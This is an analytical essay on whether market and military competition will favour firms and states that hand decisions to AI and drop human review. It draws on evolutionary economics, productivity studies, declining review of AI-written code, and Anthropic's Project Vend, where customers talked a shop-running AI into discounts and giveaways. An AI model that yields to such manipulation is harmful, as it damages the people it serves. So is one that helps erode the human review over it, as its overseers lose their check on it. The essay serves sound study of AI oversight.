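Nelson and Winter distinguished routines for daily operations, routines for investment, and routines for changing other routines. A firm could delegate any of these to an AI system, which might order stock, choose where to build warehouses, or decide how the firm reorganizes its work. Delegation of the third kind would be especially persistent, because an AI system that controls how the firm revises its procedures also has a large influence on whether the firm ever returns decisions to people.

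In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) treat routines and the habits of individual employees as the things that replicate, and firms as their carriers. A firm's fate in the market determines the fate of its routines. Habits spread only indirectly, because nobody can copy them from one brain to another. An apprentice watches a skilled worker and practises until she can do something similar. She may pick up irrelevant mannerisms and miss a step that the worker no longer notices performing.

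The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that selection tends to favour organizations that change slowly. Customers and lenders prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they have done. That requires structures that stay much the same from day to day, and such structures are hard to change. On this view, inertia is often a by-product of the qualities that helped an organization survive.

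Inertia would slow delegation and make it harder to reverse. A hospital with established procedures may take years to let AI schedule its operations, even if a neighbouring hospital does so successfully. Once it has rebuilt its staffing and records around the system, it may take just as long to go back. The heeding rate *h* would then be low even if the hospital's director wanted to act on a warning. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports a similar result from Daniel Levinthal's models of complex organizations, in which an organization is less able to find and adopt a better arrangement the more its parts depend on one another.

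The survey also describes research by Elizabeth Pontikes and William Barnett, who found that firms need a consistent commitment to an area of knowledge before they can exploit it in the market. Firms that moved into an area only once its value was clear gained less from it. If delegation works like this, late imitators would not catch up easily, so early delegators would keep their advantage longer. More of the change would then come from selection and less from imitation.

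A small advantage matters only if inertia is fairly strong. Suppose delegating firms have a growth advantage of 0.05, and firms also switch in both directions for reasons unrelated to growth, such as a merger or a new chief executive. If this switching returns a tenth of delegated activity to people each year and passes a tenth of all other activity to AI, delegation settles at about 56 percent. Switching alone would produce 50 percent, so selection adds only about six percentage points. If a hundredth switches in each direction instead, delegation settles at about 84 percent.

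### How strongly markets select

Even firms with stable practices may not face much selection. In 1994, Carroll and Harrison simulated competition using models calibrated to a large body of evidence on organizations. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the simulated populations took a very long time to settle, and in many cases a stronger strategy failed to displace a weaker one that was established early. Human-run firms that already have customers and licences might therefore survive for decades against competitors with a better method. The same effect would protect firms that delegated to AI early, if they turned out to be the weaker type.

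Luck can also distort selection. The survey summarizes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on both skill and luck. Luck is occasionally extreme and tends to persist from one period to the next. Over time, the very best results increasingly come from luck, and selection can end up favouring less skilled firms. Barnett found that large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, so those that survive are often weaker competitors than the small organizations that survive without such protection. A large bank that delegated badly might therefore outlast a small one that delegated well.

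Economists can measure selection more directly with census records. They divide the growth of an industry's productivity (its output for a given amount of labour and other inputs) into three parts: improvements inside plants or shops that stay open, activity moving towards the more productive of these, and new plants or shops replacing those that close. The division resembles the Price equation with an extra term for entry and exit. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied the method to US manufacturing and retailing, and found that entry and exit mattered far more in retailing.

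The strength of selection depends on the industry, so a single value of *s* for the whole economy could be badly misleading. If AI follows the older pattern, selection would spread delegation fastest where new businesses open easily and old ones close often. Where the same plants operate for decades, delegation would spread mainly through changes inside existing firms, and their leaders would have more chance to act on a warning.

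However, Bottazzi and colleagues in 2010, and Dosi and colleagues in 2015, found only a weak link between how productive firms are and how fast they grow. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson showed in 2008 that markets select businesses for profitability, which depends on the prices they can charge as well as on their efficiency. A firm that keeps people in charge could therefore survive with higher costs if its customers were willing to pay higher prices.

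That weak link can make selection much slower. Suppose delegation made firms 30 percent more productive. If each 10 percent of extra productivity added half a percentage point to annual growth, delegating firms would grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster than their rivals and would need about 300 years to go from 1 percent of an industry to half of it. If each 10 percent added five points, they would need about 31 years. Both conversion rates are invented, but they show why a large productivity gain from AI would not by itself mean that delegating firms would soon take over.

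The evidence on productivity and growth therefore favours the sceptics, at least on pure selection. But it comes from firms run by people. A very productive firm run by people may grow slowly because it can't find enough good managers, or because its methods work badly when others use them. If AI removed those obstacles, very productive firms might grow much faster than they have in the past.

### Too few generations

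In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky bases his doubt that companies evolve on seven conditions that would together make selection strong enough to build complex features.

1. There are entities that replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. The rate at which they reproduce also varies substantially.
4. The characteristics and the rate of reproduction stay correlated.
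5. Offspring inherit characteristics with high fidelity over many generations.
6. A significant fraction of the breeding population is newly born at frequent intervals.
7. All of this remains true through many repetitions.

Corporations don't pass on their traits reliably. Much of a company's character comes from its key officers, and a spin-off doesn't get a copy of the parent's chief executive. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can accumulate over only about four generations before its effects fade. DNA, by contrast, is copied with roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3 percent advantage can take 768 generations to spread through a population, and another gene that depends on it can then begin to spread. Yudkowsky estimated that corporations had been through ten generations at most.

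He doesn't deny that incompetent companies go bankrupt, or that the survivors are more competent as a result. He compares companies to stars. We are less likely to see stars that exploded soon after they formed, but the stars that lasted don't pass on their durability to new ones, so nobody expects stars to develop intricate features for burning longer. He credits the intricate features of companies to human intelligence. People design a new way of doing business, which might take a thousand bits of information to specify, and bankruptcy then adds a few bits by eliminating some of the designs.

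One reader replied that selection can matter without producing anything complex, and gave the example of a population of tiny self-replicating machines, each with a circuit that stops it from copying itself indefinitely. If a single error in one machine's code produces offspring without a working circuit, those offspring multiply exponentially, even though selection has acted only once.

This reply is convincing for firms, but only within limits. Choosing between existing ways of running a company takes far less selection than designing one. Seven bits, or yes-or-no answers, are enough to pick one type out of a hundred, so the few bits that Yudkowsky allows could be enough. The argument also doesn't require many generations of firms. If a retailer that delegates to AI grows tenfold, AI makes a larger share of retail decisions even if the retailer creates no spin-offs.

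The reply works best if delegation is a simple trait, which it partly is. A firm can remove a buyer's veto by changing one software setting, and every branch can follow the same rule the next morning. But profitable delegation also requires accurate data, a system that suits the business, and a way to handle unusual cases. If each firm had to work these out for itself and lost them when a manager left, the growth advantage might not last long enough for selection to have much effect.

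However, firms can buy much of the complicated part of the trait. Developers design the AI system and sell the same version to thousands of companies, so competition among those companies does not have to produce that part. This fits Yudkowsky's own account, in which intelligent designers supply the complexity and the market removes some of the results. Even if a whole industry buys the same system, firms can differ in the simple part of the trait, which is how much human review they keep.

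Good methods don't always spread, even when they are easy to describe. In the comments, one reader says successful corporate ideas are likely to be copied. Another replies that few American companies had adopted W. Edwards Deming's methods of statistical quality control, despite decades of effort to introduce them. This is an anecdote, but it fits the evidence on inertia. Slow copying would delay delegation among existing firms and give those that already delegate more time to outgrow the others.

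### Who does the breeding?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise a different objection, about the kind of selection involved. In a reply to Hendrycks that Boudry summarizes in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), they agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but argue that Hendrycks is wrong to expect selfish and power-seeking systems to result.

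Dogs meet the same conditions, yet most are friendly, because breeders control which dogs have puppies and select against aggression. Boudry and Friederich think AI is domesticated in a similar way. Developers decide which models to build and release, and customers and regulators influence those decisions. When a chatbot behaves dangerously, its developer hurries to correct it. Selection tends to produce selfishness only when nobody chooses the outcome. Boudry accepts that AI systems competing for survival without human control could become dangerous, but in early 2025 he saw no sign that this was about to happen.

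Even if they are right, the argument about delegation largely holds. A perfectly obedient AI system could still help a delegating firm outgrow its rivals, and executives would probably hand more decisions to a system that never disobeyed them.

It is harder to say whether anyone breeds firms the way developers breed models. No single person controls which companies grow. Lenders, customers and regulators all have some influence, and each chooses for their own reasons. If insurers that delegate to AI charge less, a driver who picks the cheapest car insurance helps them grow without trying to promote automated decisions. Darwin, in a passage that Boudry quotes, recognized that people select both methodically and unconsciously, and wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A customer sees the price and how quickly the insurer pays, but usually doesn't know whether a person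 reviewed the claim.

The comparison with domestication applies to some organizations. Boudry points out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and punish companies that neglect it. He cites the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which exposed serious security failures and led to legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Passengers and courts were selecting among companies as well as aircraft. A banking regulator could deliberately do something similar by refusing to let a bank expand unless people reviewed its larger loans.

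A population of firms can therefore be more or less domesticated, depending on whether the people who control money and permission to operate can observe delegation and whether they object to it. Hodgson and Knudsen note that artificial selection is a special case of natural selection, so a breeder changes the direction of selection without stopping it. Boudry and Friederich's argument gives a reason to think competition could favour firms that keep people in charge, but it doesn't show that competition does so now, when most customers choose firms for other reasons.

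### Firms that could be copied exactly

Yudkowsky's objection about inheritance rests on the fact that nobody can copy a good human manager. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this would change if companies became fully automated. Their managers and workers would be software, so a successful company could copy them exactly. A team that worked well could run in a second location with the same skills and knowledge of how to work together.

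Such copying would avoid the indirect route that Hodgson and Knudsen describe. A new employee has to reconstruct a colleague's habits by watching her, whereas a copied AI system starts with whatever produced the original's behaviour, including its responses to situations that have not arisen yet. Companies already transfer documents and computer programs to one another, often in vast quantities, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post notes. In a fully automated firm, nearly everything that now depends on employees' memories could be transferred in the same form.

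Exact copying would help most with two of Yudkowsky's seven conditions, replication and inheritance. It could also shorten the time between generations, since a firm could start a new branch without recruiting and training its staff. This could strengthen the weak link between firms' productivity and their growth. A well-run restaurant group may take years to find managers who can repeat its success in another city. If it could copy its managers, it could expand as fast as it found premises, money and customers.

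A copied company would still not receive a second set of customers, and a copied bank would need its own capital and perhaps its own licence. Two identical firms would also face different landlords and lawsuits, and would soon begin to learn different things. Exact copying also reduces variation. Yudkowsky argues that a population of tiny machines hardly evolves if every machine is a perfect copy and errors cannot pass to its offspring. A company that copied itself ten thousand times would spread its existing methods very quickly, but people or AI systems would have to alter some of the copies before competition could improve on those methods.

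Human oversight could be part of what a company copies. If its AI managers followed a rule that certain decisions must go to a person, every copy would follow it, without the gradual neglect that occurs in human offices. But the company could not copy its human reviewers. If it had one for every hundred AI managers, it would have to recruit another each time it added a hundred, while a rival that required no review could expand without recruiting anyone.

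## Whether delegating to AI makes firms grow faster

Removing human reviewers helps a firm grow only if the reviewers cost more than they are worth. To test whether they do, researchers would have to compare firms that let an AI system decide with firms that use the same system only as an adviser. Most studies instead compare firms that use AI, or robots, with firms that don't.

Suppose three lenders compete. The first has no credit model and grows by 2 percent a year. The second gives its loan officers a model's advice and grows by 6 percent. The third lets the same model decide and grows by 7 percent. The automated lender outgrows the one without a model by five percentage points, but four of those points come from having the model. If its chief executive heeded an honest warning and put her officers back in charge, with the model advising them, she would give up only one of those points.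 If the automated lender had been growing by only 5 percent, the same change would make it grow faster.

### Robots and early investment in AI

Industrial robots make few decisions, but research on them shows what happens to firms that automate and to rivals that don't. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) compares Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots between 1990 and 2016 with manufacturers that did not. Better-performing firms were more likely to buy robots, so the researchers adjusted for earlier differences. According to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, adopters' output rose by 20 to 25 percent within four years. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10 percent of their jobs, and their output and chances of survival also fell. About two-thirds of the productivity growth due to robots came from improvements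 inside the adopting firms. The remaining third came from selection, as labour moved to adopters from other firms.

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) made the same comparison among 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The value that adopters added to their materials grew about 20 percent more than other firms' did. Using the overlap between firms' markets, they estimated that a firm's employment fell by about 2.5 percent for every ten-point rise in robot adoption among its competitors.

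*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) compared US companies that hired many AI specialists between 2010 and 2018 with companies that hired few. An increase of one standard deviation in AI staff went with 19.5 percent more sales over the eight years. The growth came mainly from new products, and sales per worker did not change. The companies also employed more people, so the study gives little evidence that firms were removing humans from decisions.

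A growth advantage of 19.5 percent over eight years is about 2.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, the heavy investors would need about two centuries to go from 1 percent of an industry to half. The robot studies imply an advantage of four to six points a year, which would shorten this to roughly a century if it lasted. It may not, because a robot that raises output by 25 percent does so only once. Firms with 10 percent of an industry would reach about 12 percent and stay there until another machine raised their output again.

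### Start-ups and large companies in 2026

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

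The firms that studied these cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, so the experiment compares broad use of AI with narrower use. Those firms also completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue of the other group. Some of them delegated work to AI, including a field-services firm that replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a chain of AI modules. But the results don't separate firms like this from firms that asked AI for advice about strategy.

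The programme lasted ten weeks, and the firms were small. One start-up celebrated for its progress went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers. Nearly doubling revenue from such a low base is weak evidence of how fast an established company would grow. The largest gains went to firms at or above the 90th percentile, so a typical firm should expect a smaller gain.

The experiment showed the treated firms what other firms had done, so it is good evidence that imitation can spread AI quickly once firms know what to copy. The treated firms also wanted 39.5 percent less outside capital. Investors and lenders help determine which firms survive and grow, but they have less influence over how much a firm delegates to AI when it needs less of their money.

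AI that only advises has done worse in at least one trial. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment in Kenya that gave randomly chosen small businesses an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on their revenue or profit. The two experiments can't show whether AI helps firms more when it acts than when it advises, because the Kenyan trial used an older model and very different firms, and neither experiment gave some firms an adviser and others the same system with authority to decide.

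Large companies report more use of AI without a matching effect on profits. McKinsey collected 1,719 survey responses from people in business in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents, which can carry out several steps of work on their own, rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports. Among smaller companies, it stayed at 22 percent. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share who credited it with any contribution to their organization's operating profit was essentially unchanged.

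The survey has no comparison group and records managers' impressions. Flat profits could mean that agents don't achieve much, or that competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers. If every insurer in a market cuts the cost of handling claims with the same software, premiums may fall without any insurer earning more or outgrowing the others. An insurer without the software could still lose customers because its costs are higher, but asking AI users about their profits would not reveal that.

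Company records are more encouraging than the survey. Babina, He and Jiang (2026) found in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* that firms investing more in AI had faster productivity growth in recent years, though not over the previous decade. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) puts the difference at about one percentage point a year from 2018 to 2024. Babina, He and Jiang attribute it to knowledge that a firm gains from its own experience with AI. If they are right, the advantage should persist, because rivals that buy the same software would still lack that experience.

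This study, too, counts AI-skilled employees and compares firms that invest more in AI with those that invest less. Babina (2026) reviews such measures in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* and warns that they capture different things, such as inventing AI or using it, and can lead to different conclusions. A count of AI specialists can't show whether a manager or a model made the final decision.

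### Software, where people have become the slow stage

The most detailed evidence comes from programming, because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. They save changes to a program in small batches called commits, then bundle the commits into a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main program. They then publish a new version, called a release.

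Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Tools that suggest the next lines of code raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased while total use of them did not. So most of the extra code hasn't brought more customers to the firms that wrote it.

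Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula for a single stage is:

*Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

*X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort on review, and *Y* is finished output. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by only 21 percent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by 26 percent. If the firm could double both the code and the review effort, output would double.

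The formula explains why adopting AI has so far given firms less growth than the coding figures suggest. But it also implies that automating review could be worth far more than automating coding was, if the automated review is as good as human review. A manager who has already paid for AI coders would then have a strong reason to remove the people who check the AI's code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer had asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times the early 2025 level. The study compared each developer before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use did not change to estimate the general trend. Its preferred estimate is that AI accounted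 for an increase of about 46 percent, although developers chose when to adopt it.

Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, and the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while silent approvals stayed at about half. The officer had set a target for output, and his measure of success did not reflect the loss of review.

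The loss did no obvious harm during the study. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and the share of pull requests merged stayed nearly flat. But these measures miss software failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. Their estimate also counts the move to automated review as part of AI's total effect, so it does not show how much of the extra output came from faster coding and how much from lighter review. The right comparison would have been a company that used the same coding tools but kept human review of every change.

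Human review is declining elsewhere, but unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. Among the contributors who now delegate the most, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. They were therefore already less inclined to have others check their work before coding agents were in use.

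### Hiring

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments in which AI took over a job that people normally do. The researchers worked with a recruitment company on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). After an initial screen, some applicants spoke to a human interviewer, some to an AI voice agent, and some could choose. In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardized test.

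AI-led interviews produced 12 percent more job offers than interviews led by people, 18 percent more job starts, and 17 percent more applicants still employed after 30 days. The AI helped the company find more workers it considered acceptable. Because the last two figures are so close, new employees seem to have been about equally likely to stay for 30 days whether an AI or a person had interviewed them.

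Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite, so a company that relied on their judgment would have kept its human interviewers and filled fewer jobs. Firms that happened to try the unpopular method would have had the advantage, which is how Alchian thought competition could work against informed opinion.

But the experiment compared AI interviewers with human ones, and people made the hiring decisions in both cases. It had no group in which the company hired automatically on the AI's assessment. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, about 7 percent of the AI interviews also had technical problems, and recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes. As in software, automating one stage gave the people at the next stage more work.

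*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), an older study of simpler technology, comes closer to that comparison. In it, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 firms that had introduced a computer-scored test to grade applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the grades. Employees stayed longer after the firms introduced testing, but managers who more often overruled the test hired employees who left sooner, even when their pools of applicants were similar.

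All of these managers had the same kind of advice, so the study compares managers who relied on it more with those who relied on it less, which is close to the comparison that matters. The study concludes that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. If so, a firm could gain by limiting its managers' discretion. However, managers were not randomly told to overrule the test, and those who did so often may have been worse managers in other ways. The study measured how long employees stayed, which affects a firm's costs, but not whether the firm grew.

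### When a person improves on the AI's decision

A manager can worsen results by overruling a good test or improve them by catching a bad recommendation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Pooling them allows a comparison between AI that advises people and AI that decides directly, but on individual tasks, not across whole firms.

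On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to fall short of the better one on decisions, such as classifying an image or predicting an outcome, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Adding the AI's advice helped when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, giving a person the final decision usually made the outcome worse.

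So a firm gains from removing the person only where the AI is already better at the particular decision. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since become more capable, so the number of such decisions has probably grown, which favours the pessimists. But higher accuracy does not always mean higher profit. A person who wrongly overrules the AI on a hundred small refunds but prevents one ruinous contract may lower the average accuracy of a company's decisions while saving it money.

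Newer field evidence indicates that how a firm divides the work also matters. In many of the pooled experiments, the person and the AI judged the same case and the person decided whom to believe. In the interview experiment, the AI collected information and the recruiter judged it, and the combination did better than people alone. The software company illustrates a different problem, which is that a reviewer with twice the usual load may approve changes without reading them closely, whereas an experimenter can make sure that people look at each case. A firm can then pay to keep a person in the process but get little benefit from that person's judgment.

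### An AI system in charge of a shop

Almost every study so far covers a single stage of a firm's work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs tried something closer to full delegation in *Project Vend*. For about a month in 2025, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It looked for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people restocked the shelves.

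Claude lost money. It sold some items for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it did not make the sale. Claude was quite good at finding unusual products on request, so these were failures of commercial judgment.

Anthropic published a second round of results in December 2025. Newer models ran the shop considerably better, and it lost money in far fewer weeks. Part of the improvement came from better tools and from procedures such as checking a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Adding a second AI system to act as chief executive helped much less. Customers could still exploit the shop. When Anthropic placed a version in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation.

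The project had no comparison shop in which Claude advised a human manager. Customers often tried to trick Claude, so the project tested one weakness severely but is a poor guide to ordinary trade. Still, a human manager with a veto could easily have prevented the losses from discounts. The models available in late 2026 are stronger and may have lost this weakness, but the 2025 results can't show whether they have.

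### Which decisions reward a firm for removing the person

The best evidence that removing human judgment helps concerns frequent decisions of one type whose results a firm can check within months. The clearest case is entry-level hiring, where managers who overruled a test tended to make worse hires. The pooled experiments suggest that removing human judgment also helps in classification and prediction tasks where AI is more accurate than people. In both cases, researchers found better decisions but did not test whether those decisions made firms grow faster.

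Letting AI act without a person has cost money where customers could bargain with it or deceive it, as in Anthropic's shop. It also lowers accuracy where people know more about the case than the AI does. The evidence on code review is less clear. One company let a third of its code changes through without human review and did not have to reverse a larger share of them, but software faults can take years to appear.

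No published study appears to have compared firms that let AI decide with firms that use the same AI as an adviser. Decisions about mergers or new markets are especially hard to test, because a company makes few of them and waits years for the results. Routine decisions would be easier to test. A chain with several hundred shops could let AI order stock in all of them, give managers a veto in half, and compare sales and closures over several years.

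Until someone does this, the second premise, that delegation brings growth, rests mostly on evidence about adoption. Firms that automate have often grown faster, sometimes at their rivals' expense, but a leader who heeds the warning can still use AI for advice and would give up only the extra gain from letting it decide. That extra gain may be very small in a firm where reviewers have time to spare, but it could be most of the gain from AI in a firm where hundreds of finished changes are waiting for one reviewer.

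## Selection among states and armed forces

Few wars destroy a state, but an army that fights badly can lose its country, whereas a company that keeps too many people in charge may lose customers for years and still pay its bills. War therefore seems to offer pessimists better evidence than business does. Competition can spread delegation among armed forces only if the losers disappear or shrink, or if the survivors copy the winners. A warning is more likely to prevent copying than to keep the losers from disappearing or shrinking.

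### States compared with firms

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, applied economic selection to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states to protect them, so each must secure its own survival, much as a firm must earn its own profits. Waltz did not think rulers were especially good at this. *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, recalls that Waltz disliked the word "rationality" and relied on selection instead. States often ignore the balance of power, and those that do tend to fall behind. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) traces this reasoning to Alchian and the economists who followed him, although Waltz's book cites none of them.

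Waltz described two ways in which successful conduct spreads among states. Competition weakens or removes states that perform poorly (selection), and states copy those that do well (imitation, which he called socialization). An army that delegated to AI effectively could therefore spread its methods by defeating other armies or by impressing them enough that they copy it.

The best-known historical evidence for selection comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who counted about five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. In his account, war eliminated many of them and shaped the survivors. Rulers needed taxes to pay soldiers, and they needed officials, records and courts to collect the taxes. These institutions outlasted the war and made the next one easier to fight. Hardly any rulers set out to create a modern state, but those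 who could not build these institutions lost territory to those who could.

Tilly also emphasized that rulers had to bargain with the people who supplied money and soldiers. Because these people could resist, rulers granted them parliaments, legal rights and eventually pensions. This supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that states have served their people partly because they needed them. A state that won its wars with AI-run weapons would still need taxes, but it would need fewer soldiers and might concede less to its people.

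### A peaceful tribe beside an aggressive one

In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), Andrew Bard Schmookler imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can live in peace if all of them choose to. But if one wants to conquer the rest, each of its neighbours faces one of four outcomes.

1. Destruction. The aggressor kills the tribe's people and takes their land.
2. Absorption. The aggressor conquers the tribe and reorganizes it to serve the conquerors.
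3. Withdrawal. The tribe flees to somewhere remote and poor, and the aggressor takes the land it has left.
4. Imitation. The tribe stays and defends itself, which means adopting the aggressor's weapons and organization.

The aggressor's way of life spreads in every case. The first three outcomes are selection, because the aggressor gains people or land while the others lose them. The fourth is imitation under threat, and it becomes a race if the tribe arms itself before anyone has attacked.

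The parable is relevant to the question about honest warnings because the peaceful tribes don't have to be persuaded that organizing for war is good. They may know exactly how it will harm them, and the fourth tribe still does it. As in Alchian's argument, a single exception is enough to start the process.

However, each peaceful tribe in the parable meets the aggressor alone. Rendall points out that coalitions have repeatedly defeated states that tried to dominate their regions. A coalition still needs force, but ten tribes that pool their warriors can each remain less warlike than the enemy. Similarly, allies whose combined forces were several times larger than a delegating rival's could keep some human review that would ruin any one of them if it fought alone. The parable also assumes that the aggressor's methods make it stronger. For AI, that assumption is the second premise, which researchers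 have not yet established.

Schmookler holds that the overall direction of civilization was inevitable, but that particular events were not. He calls selection for power an extremely important force but does not claim it is the only one. Antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty, for example, spread because people wanted them. He also concedes that a long trend towards more powerful societies does not prove that selection for power caused it, since many of the same changes helped people achieve other goals. In his view, the process favours powerful societies whether or not they promote human welfare. Powerful societies have often fed their people well, but they might stop if their power no longer depended on it.

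Scholars who study a single invention closely usually find that people had real choices about how to build and use it. In a 2015 paper on technological determinism, Allan Dafoe accepts this but argues that competition narrows those choices across many societies and long periods. A society may reject a useful weapon on religious or moral grounds, but if its neighbours adopt the weapon and grow richer or stronger, they may conquer that society, outgrow it, or frighten it into following them. By this reasoning, a government that restrained its army's use of AI for ten years would be weak evidence against the pessimists. This also makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can describe any case of restraint as temporary.

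### Few states die

Selection by conquest has nearly stopped. *State Death* (Fazal, 2007) examines two centuries of invasion and occupation and argues that a norm against conquest, backed by the United States, has largely prevented violent takeovers of states since 1945. North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is one exception. But when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months, even though the Kuwaiti army had collapsed almost at once.

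Even before 1945, the states that lost their independence were not always the worst run. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. Rendall quotes John Setear, who noted that Germany occupied Belgium and Norway in the Second World War but not Switzerland and Sweden, and doubted that the quality of their foreign policies explained the difference. If a buffer state kept people in charge of its army and then lost its independence, its geography might explain the loss better than its caution about AI.

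State deaths also cluster around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars, with long quiet periods between them. An average rate of selection would therefore be misleading, because the growth advantage of a better-organized army could be close to zero for forty years and then very large for five.

Rendall replies that a state's fitness should be measured by its expected influence on international relations, not by whether it survives. Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive with very different policies, and Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands survived after they stopped competing as great powers. Becoming a great power and remaining one is hard. He compares states to shops, noting that corner shops outnumber branches of Walmart but the giant chains define the market.

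The argument about delegation concerns shares of activity, so it could hold even if every state survived. A country that kept people in charge of its forces could stay independent indefinitely while its share of the world's military strength shrank. The change could still be slow. If delegating states' forces grew three percentage points a year faster than other states' forces, their share of the world's military strength would take about 46 years to rise from one-third to two-thirds.

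Most governments, then, would lose influence by heeding an honest warning, but would not necessarily endanger the state. The Dutch have lived comfortably with less influence since the eighteenth century. But the governments whose choices matter most may be the least willing to accept such a loss. Rendall argues that states that rise to the top and stay there tend to behave as if they wanted as much influence as possible, because states that don't are less likely to get there.

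He also describes selection within states, which can work in the opposite direction. Voters in liberal democracies care a great deal about their security and less about expansion, and they elect politicians who share these priorities. As with a firm's departments in the Price equation, the result depends on which level of selection is stronger. Democratic voters might similarly remove a government that gave up human control of weapons, but the leaders of an authoritarian rival would not have to face voters.

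### Copying a rival's army

Defeat rarely removes a state, so military methods probably spread more by copying than by the elimination of losers. Rendall says that social organisms can reproduce by having babies or by having students. A state's babies are its colonies, and the United States is the only clear case of a colony that became a great power. Students, the states that copy another's methods, are far more common. Modern nationalism helped Napoleon's France conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it and then overtook France. An innovation can therefore spread everywhere and still ruin the country that started it. Delegation to AI could do the same, so an early lead may not guarantee a lasting advantage.

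João Resende-Santos found in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) that the South American states facing greater threats copied foreign militaries sooner and more thoroughly. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, armies around the world took an interest in Prussian methods. Chile hired German officers in the 1880s, although it had just won a war against Peru and Bolivia. Argentina, which had a border dispute with Chile, later turned to German instructors too, and Brazil then began its own reforms. Fear of their neighbours led all three to copy a distant army they had never fought.

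Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains why some innovations spread faster than others by looking at how much money each requires and how much an organization has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and few navies have ever operated large ones, although the British navy had a ship with a full-length flight deck by 1918.

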